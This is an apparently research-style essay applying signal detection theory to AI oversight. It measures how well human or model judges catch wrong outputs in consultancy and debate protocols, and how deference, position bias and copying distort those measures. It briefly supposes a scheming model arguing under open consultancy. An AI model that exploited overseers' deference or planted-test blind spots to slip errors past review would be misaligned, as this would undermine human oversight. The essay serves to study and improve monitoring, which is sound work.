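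Participants who are told nothing about the error rate guess it and revise their guess as they notice mistakes, so their threshold drifts during the experiment. Much of this problem remains if the information is vague. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For someone with a d' of 1, the best c would be 0.41 if they took this to mean 60% correct and 2.94 if they took it to mean 95% (own calculation). It is safer to tell participants the actual error rate and keep it the same in every condition.

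Language models can also be biased towards accepting an answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts until its confidence matched the true odds. This makes sense for comparing protocols, but it removes the bias that a study of deference is meant to measure, so such a study should also report c for the untrained judge.

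The wording of the judge's instructions can have a large effect. In their main experiments, Elasky and colleagues told the judge to work through an example, to treat the model's defence of its own answer as biased, to demand a concrete failing input before calling a program wrong, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. For one pair of models, removing these instructions raised macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed it in debate, which cut debate's lead from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the original wording had pushed the judge into overruling right answers. A shift in the judge's threshold could produce that effect, but one cannot tell from macro-F1 whether the judge's discrimination also changed.

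If half the outputs in an experiment are wrong and the overseer knows this proportion, the measured criterion applies only to those conditions. To measure how far people lean towards acceptance in ordinary use, an experiment has to keep errors as rare as they ordinarily are, which means running more trials to include enough of them. The estimate of d' should carry over to ordinary use better than the criterion does, provided that people check outputs equally carefully in both settings.

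### Hide which trials are tests

That proviso often fails. An overseer who knows that an output is a test will probably examine it more closely than the hundredth routine output of the day, so the measured d' will reflect the overseer's best effort. The researcher who replied to Roger foresaw practical difficulty in keeping judges attentive and in "preventing premature deferral to the model once it becomes reasonably trustworthy".

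An organisation can test overseers during their normal work by mixing in outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. It needs both kinds, because wrong outputs alone let it estimate H but not F. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real mistakes, because obvious ones inflate H, and they have to be rare. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and planted errors make up another 5% of the stream, overseers see twice as many errors as before and may lower their threshold for flagging an output. Overseers can be told that tests will occur without being told which outputs are tests. Someone has to remove any planted error that the overseers miss before it does harm.

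Participants in a laboratory experiment know that every trial is a test, so their d' is probably higher than it would be in routine work.

### Assigned or self-chosen answers

In ordinary consultancy the researcher assigns the consultant an answer. Every question appears with both its right and its wrong answer, so the two sets of trials are equally difficult. But on half the runs the consultant must argue for a false answer, often one it would not have given. Michael and colleagues found that judges scored 80% with AI consultants and 74% with human ones, at least partly because the AI consultants were much worse at arguing for wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues note that their consultants had been trained to be honest, which may handicap a model told to defend a falsehood. A judge who spots a weak argument for an assigned wrong answer may miss a wrong answer that the consultant would have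 given unprompted, so assignment can inflate d'.

Elasky and colleagues have the opposite worry, that forcing a consultant to defend answers it would not endorse makes consultancy an artificially weak baseline. Both concerns can be right. Weak arguments for wrong answers make errors easier to detect, which raises d'. Making half of the answers wrong removes the accuracy a judge could have gained by agreeing, which lowers the score without affecting d'.

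In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, so the judge faces the kind of mistake it would meet in practice. But a model's mistakes fall on the questions it finds hard, and these tend to be hard for the judge too. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally accurate in ordinary and open consultancy when the consultant argued for right answers, but less accurate in open consultancy when it argued for wrong ones. They suggest that the difficulty of the questions explains the difference.

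Arnesen and colleagues' data show how large the effect of difficulty can be. They asked their debater model which answer it would rather defend, and it picked the right one for 66% of the questions. When the answers were assigned, consultancy judges were right 73.5% of the time on those questions and 56.7% of the time on the rest. The table shows what would happen if the same consultant chose its own answers and the judge still treated each question as before, with a neutral threshold on both kinds of question.

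| Who chooses the answer | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher assigns both answers to every question | 0.678 | 0.322 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Consultant chooses | 0.567 | 0.265 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

(Own calculation from the published accuracies. It is an illustration of the confound, so it has no interval.)

In the second row, every wrong output is for a hard question and every right output is for an easy one. The judge appears less discriminating and seems to favour acceptance, although it doesn't favour acceptance on either kind of question alone. Self-chosen answers can therefore make a judge look deferential when it isn't.

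Training could make the confound worse. In Roger's version of open consultancy, the judge's ratings reward the consultant for being convincing. Roger argues that this pushes even a scheming model towards the truth, as long as the truth is easier to argue for. The objection in another reply is that a judge without expertise may find an argument that √3 is rational just as plausible as one that it is irrational. If so, the wrong answers that remain after training will be concentrated on questions where the falsehood is more convincing. On those questions the judge's d' would be below zero.

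Assigned answers are better for comparing two protocols, and self-chosen answers are better for predicting how an overseer will cope with a particular model. One set of runs can serve both purposes if the researcher assigns both answers to every question, records which one the model would have chosen, and reports d' separately for the questions it would have got right and those it would have got wrong. In the second group, the wrong output is a mistake the model would really have made, and the right output addresses the same question. The researcher can also sample the model repeatedly and keep the questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. All the outputs are then answers the model chose itself, but this leaves out questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

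### Putting consultancy and debate on one scale

A consultancy judge hears one case and accepts or rejects it, which makes consultancy a yes/no task. When half the cases are wrong, accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F:

accuracy = ½ [Φ(d'/2 − c) + Φ(d'/2 + c)]

This is highest when c = 0, where it equals Φ(d'/2).

A debate judge hears a case for each answer and picks one, which makes debate a forced choice. Suppose each argument arouses the same suspicion as it would in consultancy, averaging d'/2 for the wrong answer and −d'/2 for the right one, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge picks the less suspicious side, so it is correct whenever the wrong argument arouses more suspicion than the right one. On average the difference between them is d'. If the two suspicions vary independently, their variances add up to 2 and the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the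 difference is above zero is then

accuracy = Φ(d'/√2)

| d' | Consultancy, neutral judge (c = 0) | Consultancy, judge leaning towards acceptance (c = 1) | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 62.1% | 76.0% |
| 1.5 | 77.3% | 68.1% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 73.9% | 92.1% |
| 2.5 | 89.4% | 79.3% | 96.1% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 84.3% | 98.3% |

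(Own calculation. Half the consultancies are for the wrong answer.)

Debate should beat consultancy by 4 to 8 percentage points for most values of d', even if the debaters never respond to each other and the judge is no better at evaluating an argument. If the judge leans towards acceptance in consultancy, debate's lead can reach 18 points, because that bias lowers accuracy in consultancy but not in debate. A ten-point lead, such as the 84% against 74% that Michael and colleagues found with human experts, therefore doesn't show by itself that rebuttal helped.

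The result depends on the two arguments providing independent evidence of equal quality. Roger uses a similar independence assumption in a toy model of debate and calls it somewhat unrealistic. If the suspicions aroused by the two arguments have a correlation of ρ, debate accuracy becomes Φ(d'/√(2(1 − ρ))). The correlation is positive if, for example, a topic makes every argument sound dubious. This shared suspicion cancels when the judge compares the two sides, so for a judge with a d' of 1, accuracy rises from 76% at ρ = 0 to 84% at ρ = 0.5. The correlation is negative if the judge already has a hunch about the answer, which makes one side look better and the other worse to the same degree. At the extreme of ρ = −1, the second argument adds nothing and accuracy falls to 69%, the same as in consultancy. The advantage of debate should therefore be smaller where the judge relies mostly on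 its own knowledge.

### Double consultancy as the control

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the two sides respond to each other. To separate the effects of these two differences, a researcher can use double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer, written by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Any gain from single to double consultancy comes from hearing both sides, including the change from a yes/no task to a forced choice. Any further gain from double consultancy to debate comes from what the debaters do differently because they have an opponent.

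Arnesen and colleagues introduced the term and ran the full comparison. The judge in their experiments answered questions about short stories but could read only the passages that the consultants or debaters quoted. Accuracy across all stages of their models' training was as follows.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy (the judge rates each side separately, and the ratings are combined) | 72% |
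| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Judges are nine percentage points more accurate in debate than in single consultancy, and seven of those points remain when the two sides cannot respond to each other. Changing the format from judging one answer to choosing between two should produce a gain of the same size. A neutral judge who scores 68% in single consultancy has a d' of 0.94, which corresponds to 75% in a forced choice (own calculation).

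Ensembled consultancy is useful because it needs no new trials if a researcher has already run each question with both answers. Combining the two ratings removes any general tendency to believe the consultant, since that tendency raises both ratings equally. In theory it should match double consultancy, but it falls three points short. This may be because the judge benefits from comparing the cases directly, or because its ratings capture only part of its impressions.

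Even the last two points may not come from rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for single-turn debates, in which neither side can answer the other, and judges were just as accurate as in two-turn debates. The trained debaters argued differently from the trained consultants. Their speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before training, while the consultants quoted 70% less (a barely significant trend) and repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training against an opponent discourages tricks that work only when nobody presents the other side. If they are right, debate helps by producing better arguments, and a judge could benefit from these without reading any rebuttal.

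Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an earlier experiment that was effectively double consultancy, because the debaters never saw each other's arguments, although they were instructed to anticipate obvious objections. Judges based on Claude 2 answered 73.1% of questions about a hidden text correctly before training, and 77.7% after the judge and debaters had trained together. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67% throughout. Seeing two one-sided cases therefore raised accuracy by about 6 points before training and 11 points after. The experiment did not include single consultancy, so it cannot show how much of the gain one case would have provided.

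Kenton and colleagues similarly found that cutting their debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy. In a single simultaneous round, neither debater sees the other's argument before making its own.

Recchia and colleagues gave half of their participants a short version of the same treatment, one argument for each answer, before everyone talked to the model. This group finished with 73% right and the other with 69%, but accuracy did not improve significantly more with the arguments than without them. In an exploratory analysis, the group with the arguments did better when the model's answer was wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and there was no significant evidence that they had become more selective about when to move. This looks more like a lower criterion than a higher d', although the experiment may have been too small to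 detect a modest improvement in discrimination. The group with the arguments also gave slightly less accurate probabilities than the other group.

In a 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant to tasks in which models wrote computer programs. The judge's macro-F1 rose by an insignificant 0.02 for one pair of models and fell by 0.06 for the other. Each consultant proposed its own program and the judge gave a separate verdict on each, so both could be right or both wrong. Because the judge never had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, the forced-choice advantage does not apply, and the result does not contradict the others. It does show that more one-sided advocacy does not help by itself. In the same study, a critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of debate's benefit, and later rounds changed almost nothing. That statement already responds to the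 proposed answer, so the finding applies to repeated rebuttal and not to a first criticism.

### Position bias, and what debate accuracy leaves out

A debate judge cannot lean towards accepting everything, because it must reject one side each time. It can still lean towards whichever argument comes first or second. This position bias is the form that the criterion takes in a forced choice. To separate it from discrimination, let P1 be the share of trials on which the judge picks the first argument when that argument is right, and P2 the share on which it picks the first argument when that argument is wrong. Then

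d' = [z(P1) − z(P2)] / √2

leaning towards the first position = ½ [z(P1) + z(P2)]

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of trials when the right answer comes first and on 62% when it comes second, so that P1 = 0.90 and P2 = 0.38. Its d' is 1.12 and its bias towards the first position is 0.49. Calculating d' from its overall accuracy of 76% would give only 1.00 (own calculation from invented figures).

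This kind of bias lowers accuracy when the order is random, but it can raise accuracy when the order is fixed. If the right answer always came first, a judge that always picked the first argument would score 100%. Kenton and colleagues report, from private communication, that the right answer did always come first in the single-order runs of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. That paper recommended judging every debate twice, with the order swapped. Kenton and colleagues found that language-model judges often show more position bias in debate than in other protocols, but that swapping made no significant difference to average accuracy, and they concluded that random order is enough. Random order does give a fair average, and a researcher who also records the order can correct d' for the bias without running extra trials.

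Position bias is unrelated to deference to the model. In most debate experiments, copies of one model argue for both answers, so trusting the model gives the judge no reason to prefer either side. A judge that believed every consultant would score 50% in consultancy but could score 76% in debate if its d' were 1, because its readiness to believe would apply equally to both arguments. Its debate score would not show how it would behave with a single model and no opponent.

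Open debate comes closer to measuring deference, because one debater defends the answer the model would choose. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, judges followed the model's choice less often in open debate than in open consultancy. They were somewhat less accurate when that choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. But the researchers reused debates with assigned sides, so the judge did not know which answer the model preferred, and any leaning towards it must have come from the arguments. A direct test would tell the judge the model's preference in a random half of the debates. If the judge picked the preferred answer more often in that half, whether it was right or wrong, the increase would measure deference.

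## Using confidence ratings to draw an ROC curve

Plain accept/reject verdicts give only one point on a graph of H against F, and many curves pass through it. Suppose H = 0.625 and F = 0.21. If the overseer's suspicion follows equally wide bell curves for right and wrong outputs, d' is 1.13, and lowering the threshold until the overseer rejects half of the right outputs (F = 0.5) would raise H to 0.87. Under some rival theories, H and F rise by equal amounts, so H would reach 0.915. Choosing between the theories requires several points from the same overseer at different thresholds.

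Confidence ratings supply those points from one set of trials. If an overseer reports how sure it is, a researcher can count only the most confident rejections, then add progressively less confident ones, as if the overseer had applied several thresholds at once. Experiments that record a debate judge's probability or a radiologist's suspicion score already contain the necessary data.

### A worked rating table

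In this example, an overseer sees 200 wrong and 200 right outputs. It accepts or rejects each one and rates its confidence as guessing, fairly sure or certain. Together, the verdict and confidence give a rating from 1 (certainly right) to 6 (certainly wrong), where 4, 5 and 6 are rejections. Each row of the table gives the rates that result from counting that rating and all higher ones as rejections.

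| Rating | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.025 | −0.64 | −1.96 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 42 | 14 | 0.47 | 0.095 | −0.08 | −1.31 | 1.24 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 31 | 23 | 0.625 | 0.21 | 0.32 | −0.81 | 1.13 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 28 | 34 | 0.765 | 0.38 | 0.72 | −0.31 | 1.03 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 27 | 55 | 0.90 | 0.655 | 1.28 | 0.40 | 0.88 | −0.84 |
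| 1 | 20 | 69 | 1 | 1 | | | | |

(Own calculation from invented counts.)

The strictest threshold counts only ratings of 6. The overseer gave a 6 to 52 of the 200 wrong outputs and 5 of the 200 right ones, so the first point is at F = 0.025 and H = 0.26. Adding the ratings of 5 brings the totals to 94 and 19, which puts the second point at F = 0.095 and H = 0.47. The point from the last row is always (1, 1), so six levels give five useful points. Straight lines from (0, 0) through these points to (1, 1) complete the ROC curve.

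The area under the curve (AUC) is the sum of the strips between neighbouring points, where each strip's area is its width times its average height. The first strip is 0.025 × (0 + 0.26)/2 = 0.003, the second is 0.07 × (0.26 + 0.47)/2 = 0.026, and all six add up to 0.767 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.81, own calculation). In a random pair of one wrong and one right output, the wrong one has the higher rating 76.7% of the time, counting ties as half, so AUC also predicts accuracy in a forced choice between the two.

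Plotting z(H) against z(F) tests the model behind d'. Two bell curves of any width produce a straight line, and two equally wide ones produce a line with a slope of exactly 1. Here the five points lie almost perfectly on a line with a slope of 0.81 (0.64 to 0.98) that crosses the vertical axis at 0.97. The results are consistent with bell curves but not with equally wide ones, although the interval only narrowly excludes 1. Even with 400 ratings, the estimate of the slope is rather imprecise.

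### Unequal widths and d_a

The slope s is the standard deviation of suspicion for right outputs divided by that for wrong ones. A slope of 0.81 means that suspicion varies about 1.2 times as much among wrong outputs as among right ones, which could happen if some mistakes were blatant and others subtle.

When the widths differ, d' changes with the threshold. In the table it falls from 1.32 to 0.88 although every row describes the same overseer. An instruction that only made this overseer more reluctant to reject would appear to sharpen its eye. The measure d_a avoids this by dividing the distance between the peaks by an average of the two widths (the root mean square):

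d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

For the fitted line, the bracket equals 0.97, which gives a d_a of 1.06 (0.84 to 1.28, own calculation). When the widths are equal, d_a equals d'. The area under the smooth curve is Φ(d_a/√2), or 0.774 here. This is slightly more than the sum of strips, because the straight lines between points run below the curve.

That relation is a useful check on published results. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had small language models answer trivia questions, with a correct answer as the signal and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the rating. Mistral-7B had an AUC of 0.713 and a d_a of 1.97, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.773 and a d_a of 1.39. Cacioli concludes from d_a that Mistral discriminates better, but Llama has the higher AUC. Converting the AUCs with the formula gives d_a values of only 0.80 for Mistral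 and 1.06 for Llama (own calculation). Cacioli warns that nearly empty rating bins distorted the Mistral estimates. When the two measures disagree this much, the fitted model has failed, and the ranking should not rest on d_a.

A weakness of AUC is that it counts thresholds nobody would use. An overseer with equal widths and the same d_a of 1.06, and so the same AUC, would catch 18% of wrong outputs at a false-alarm rate of 0.025, compared with 26% in the table. This difference matters more than the total area for a deferential overseer, which works at the far left of the curve.

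Pooling can also produce unequal widths. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give an example in which half of the signals are easy to detect, with a d' of 3, and half are hard, with a d' of 1. Every bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, but analyzing the two kinds of signal together gives an estimate of 1.32 for the signals, which corresponds to a slope of 0.76. More data would make this false result look more certain. Pooling people of different ability has the same effect, so the hierarchical models that suit data with repeated items and overseers also suit ratings.

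### Moving the threshold with stated error rates and payoffs

A researcher can also trace the curve from verdicts alone, by telling the overseer in one condition that errors are rare and in another that they are common, or by changing the penalty for each kind of mistake. Each condition adds one point to the curve. If the equal-variance model is right, c should change across conditions while d' stays the same.

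In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Laubrock ran this test on six open-weight language models and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, so the signal was an AI-written text rather than a wrong output. One sentence in the prompt stated the share of AI texts. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and the shift was reliable in 42 of them. The criterion did not move in the other 24, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share was stated.

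On average, d' changed by 0.14, in no consistent direction, and the change was reliable in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had nearly uniform answers, the criterion changed reliably in all 14 and d' in only three. The model's central assumption therefore holds approximately. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d' between two prompts is weak evidence of better discrimination if the prompts also push the overseer towards one answer.

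The 24 comparisons without movement are a warning for studies of deference, because an overseer that accepts everything may still respond to a stated error rate without changing its verdicts. Laubrock could detect such responses by recording the log-odds of the two answers. Raising the stated rate from 20% to 80% should shift an ideal observer's log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 6 to 51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The size of the overshoot depended on whether the sentence named the AI share or the human share first. So telling a language model the true error rate does not ensure that it will set a sensible threshold.

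Changing the payoffs also moves the criterion, at least in the expected direction. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) warned GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 that one of two possible answers carried a high risk, and all three models shifted their criteria accordingly.

Cacioli found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, does not move only the threshold. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the criterion, but it also raised AUC by 0.07 to 0.15 and lowered accuracy. The change in temperature had altered the answers as well as the confidence in them.

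### Slope and crossing point in FlipAct

Both methods leave c with an awkward zero, because the midpoint between the bell curves depends on which items a test happens to include. FlipAct, the diagnostic that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* introduced in October 2026, replaces it with a zero fixed in advance. Each question describes a situation and a tool and asks whether using the tool is wise. A rule scores how much closer the tool would bring things to normal. A humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The researchers then fit the share of "yes" answers to a curve:

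P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a × (score − τ)])

Here the slope a replaces d', and the crossing point τ, where the model outputs "yes" half the time, replaces c. A "yes" is a decision to act, like an overseer's decision to reject, so a positive τ indicates reluctance to act. With reasoning switched off, 18 of 21 models with a well-determined τ had a positive τ.

The replacement works less well in practice. Across models, τ is almost exactly −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d'. Two models with the same c of 0.5 would have a τ of 1.5 if their d' were 1 but only 0.7 if it were 2 (own calculation), so better discrimination alone can make a model look less reluctant. The models also responded to the sign of the score but hardly at all to its size, and nine of the 21 did not reach 50% "yes" responses at any score, so their τ is an extrapolation. The researchers therefore interpret only the sign and rank of τ.

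They also reversed the question, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four of the 16 models tested this way were biased more toward the word "no" than against acting. The same check would suit any overseer that answers "accept" or "reject". Applying the whole method to oversight would require planted errors of varying seriousness, scored by a rule rather than by the model under test.

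### Getting ratings from a language model

The simplest approach is to ask the model for a number, but language models use few of the numbers available. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78 to 92% of each model's replies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of questions, though it was right on only 79% of those. An ROC curve from such ratings has two or three real points joined by straight lines. A scale from 0 to 20 gave somewhat more informative confidence, and one from 0 to 5 gave the least informative.

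Token probabilities give a finer scale, with log P("reject") − log P("accept") as the rating. This rating can rank outputs even when the verdict never changes. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models Laubrock tested gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, yet the log-odds still varied and sometimes ranked the texts backwards. Post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper articles, which no response bias could produce. An overseer that accepts everything may therefore have useful or misleading information that doesn't affect its verdicts.

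These log-odds depend on the prompt. One base model labelled 89% of short chat messages AI-written when the options came in one order and none when they came in the other, so Laubrock averaged over both orders. Laubrock also excluded conditions from the statistical comparisons if the two answer words together received less than 30% of the probability. Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, and when a model reasons at length before its verdict, that reasoning may already have determined the final word. For free-form answers, the average log-probability is an even worse rating because it partly measures how fluent the wording is.

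Researchers can instead ask for the same verdict many times and use the share of rejections as the rating. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it takes many samples and is imprecise when rejections are rare, as they are for a deferential overseer. If the chance of rejection is 1%, ten samples will contain no rejections 90% of the time (own calculation), so ten samples can hardly distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. The share of rejections also depends on the sampling temperature.

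Confidence ratings cannot correct for mislabelled answers. In a second study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) at first reported that Mistral, the least accurate of four models, had the most informative confidence. But the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. With better labels, Mistral's confidence fell from first to third in informativeness.

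### How well confidence tracks correctness

So far, the ratings have been used to measure how suspicious an output looks to the overseer. The same data can also show whether the overseer's verdicts are more reliable when it is more confident. In the worked table, its verdicts were correct 83% of the time when it was certain, 70% when it was fairly sure and 56% when it was guessing (own calculation). An organisation could send the cases where the overseer was guessing to someone else.

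Overseers are hard to compare on this ability because confidence depends on discrimination. An overseer that can barely tell right outputs from wrong ones has little basis for knowing which of its verdicts are sound. Meta-d' addresses this problem. It is the d' an ideal observer would need to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information behind the verdicts, and a lower value means some of it has been lost.

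This is different from calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Servajean and Servajean give the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% in every incorrect one. That person is badly calibrated, but their confidence perfectly separates correct responses from incorrect ones. In their experiments, all three models had M-ratios between 0.5 and 1 on every task. When the task was to notice whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, GPT-5's d' was more than twice that of each of the other two models. But its lead in M-ratio, which measures how well a model uses what it knows to judge its own answers, was too small to be clearly of practical importance.

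Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent evidence that the M-ratio is not fully independent of d' or of general overconfidence. The M-ratio also requires a choice between two responses, such as an accept/reject verdict. Open-ended answers don't meet this condition, and Cacioli withdrew an earlier M-ratio analysis for this reason. If a researcher computes both d' and meta-d' from one table of confidence against correctness, the ratio will be near 1 regardless of the model's behavior. Dai and Wang compute theirs in much this way, so their M-ratios measure self-knowledge less well than the name suggests.

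### The belief-bias dispute

Psychologists spent decades explaining an effect that may have been a shift in threshold. In experiments on belief bias, people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. They accept believable conclusions more readily, and they also seem worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion is believable. In a 1983 experiment that Trippas and colleagues describe, people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. Psychologists proposed several theories of why belief impairs reasoning, for example that people examine an argument closely only when they dislike its conclusion.

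In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit objected that subtracting acceptance rates makes sense only if the ROC is a straight line. They collected confidence ratings and found that the ROC was curved, with the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions on the same curve. They concluded that belief had shifted the threshold for accepting a conclusion but did not affect reasoning.

*The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) reprints rates from two of the 2010 experiments. The table restates these rates with an invalid argument as the signal and rejection as the response.

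| Condition | H | F | H − F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, told 85% are valid | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Abstract arguments, told 15% are valid | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Believable conclusions | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Unbelievable conclusions | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

(Own calculation of H − F, d' and c. Rotello and Heit give rates without trial counts, so there are no intervals.)

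The first two groups saw the same problems, half of them valid and none with believable or unbelievable content. Expecting valid arguments was enough to halve H − F, so the smaller H − F for believable conclusions does not prove that people reasoned worse about them. Using d' instead does not fully solve the problem, because d' also drops, from 0.62 to 0.37. If the first two points lie on one curve, its slope in z units is 1.37. Applying that slope to the other two rows gives a d_a of 1.00 for believable conclusions and 0.92 for unbelievable ones (own calculation), so the apparent impairment disappears.

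Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the ROC is straight when people give plain "valid" or "invalid" verdicts, as they did in most of the older research. They argued that an earlier model, in which belief does affect reasoning, fitted both the old and new data better. Dube and colleagues defended their conclusion the same year. *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* (2014) showed with "if … then" arguments that the shape of the curve and the effect of belief are partly separate questions. The ROC was straight, contrary to the bell-curve model, but believability still shifted only the threshold.

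Trippas and colleagues then reanalysed 22 rating studies with 993 participants, using a hierarchical model that allowed for differences between people and between arguments. They found no systematic asymmetry in the ROCs, which suggests that pooling had produced at least some of the unequal widths reported earlier, perhaps including the slope of 1.37. They concluded that probit regression on plain verdicts is good enough in this field. Believability had no general effect on discrimination, but it did affect some people's discrimination. In earlier work by Trippas, more able reasoners discriminated better when conclusions were unbelievable, while less able ones showed only a shift in threshold. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) again favoured the threshold explanation in *Belief bias is response bias*, using a two-step signal detection model.

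The 1983 figures are still hard to explain by a shift in threshold alone. They give a d' of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.30 for unbelievable ones, and both points could lie on one ROC curve only if valid arguments varied almost twice as much in strength as invalid ones (own calculation).

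## When the measures mistake deference for poor discrimination

So far, deference has meant evaluating every output but demanding strong evidence before rejecting one, which raises c and leaves d' unchanged. An overseer can also defer by copying, that is, accepting some outputs without evaluating them. Copying also raises c, but it lowers d', so it can make a capable overseer look like a poor one.

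### Accepting outputs unread

Call the share of outputs that the overseer copies g. The overseer can reject only what it reads, so copying shrinks both rates by the same factor:

H = (1 − g) × (hit rate when reading)

F = (1 − g) × (false-alarm rate when reading)

An overseer that rejects 84% of the wrong outputs it reads and 16% of the right ones has a d' of 2 and a c of 0. The table shows what a researcher would measure if this overseer copied a growing share of its verdicts.

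| Share copied | H | F | Measured d' | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.12 | 1.51 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 0.084 | 0.016 | 0.77 | 1.76 |

(Own calculation from invented rates.)

In every row, this overseer is equally good at spotting errors in the outputs it reads. A researcher who saw only the 50% row would conclude that it was lenient and mediocre at spotting errors.

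The lower d' still describes the verdicts accurately. Deferring by copying separates wrong outputs from right ones less well than raising the threshold would, because the overseer ignores blatant errors along with subtle ones. If half the outputs are wrong, the overseer in the 50% row rejects a quarter of all outputs. If it read every output and raised its threshold until it again rejected a quarter, it would catch 48% of the wrong outputs instead of 42%, and reject 2% of the right ones instead of 8% (own calculation). So d' measures how well the overseer's verdicts separate wrong outputs from right ones, but not how well they would if it read every output.

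A single hit rate and false-alarm rate are not enough to determine how often an overseer copied. H = 0.42 and F = 0.08 fit equally well an overseer that reads everything with a d' of 1.20, one that copies 25% of the time and has a d' of 1.40 when it reads, and one that copies 55% of the time and has a d' of 2.42 when it reads. The overseer could have copied at most 58% of the time, and at that rate it would have to catch every error it read (own calculation).

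### What the ROC curve shows

Confidence ratings narrow the possible explanations. The next table compares two overseers whose verdicts, without ratings, both give H = 0.42 and F = 0.08. One reads every output. The other copies half the time, has a d' of 2 when it reads, and rates every copied output "certainly right".

| F | H if it reads everything (d' = 1.2) | H if it copies half (d' = 2 when reading) |
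|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

(Own calculation.)

The first overseer's ROC is a smooth curve with an AUC of 0.80. The copier's ROC is a better curve shrunk to half size, ending at (0.5, 0.5), followed by a straight line to (1, 1). Its AUC is only 0.61. In general, copying multiplies the part of the AUC above 0.5 by (1 − g)².

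The straight section of the ROC curve appears because copied outputs get the same rating whether they are right or wrong. If the overseer instead passes on the model's own stated confidence, and that confidence is informative, the section will curve and copying will be harder to detect.

A small amount of copying can produce the same pattern in d' as unequal widths. In the previous section's rating table, d' fell from 1.32 to 0.88 as the threshold loosened. If the overseer had copied 7% of the outputs, d' on the rest would range only from 1.16 to 1.34, with no steady trend (own calculation). Those 400 ratings are consistent with both explanations. However, the overseer rated only 10% of the wrong outputs "certainly right", so if copied outputs always get that rating, it cannot have copied much more than 10%.

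A mixture model formalizes this reasoning by estimating g, d' and the thresholds together from all the ratings. Six rating levels provide ten independent rates, and the model has seven unknowns (g, d' and five thresholds), which leaves three rates to test the fit, or two if the model allows unequal widths. Plain verdicts provide only two rates for three unknowns, so the model has no unique solution without other evidence about which outputs the overseer read.

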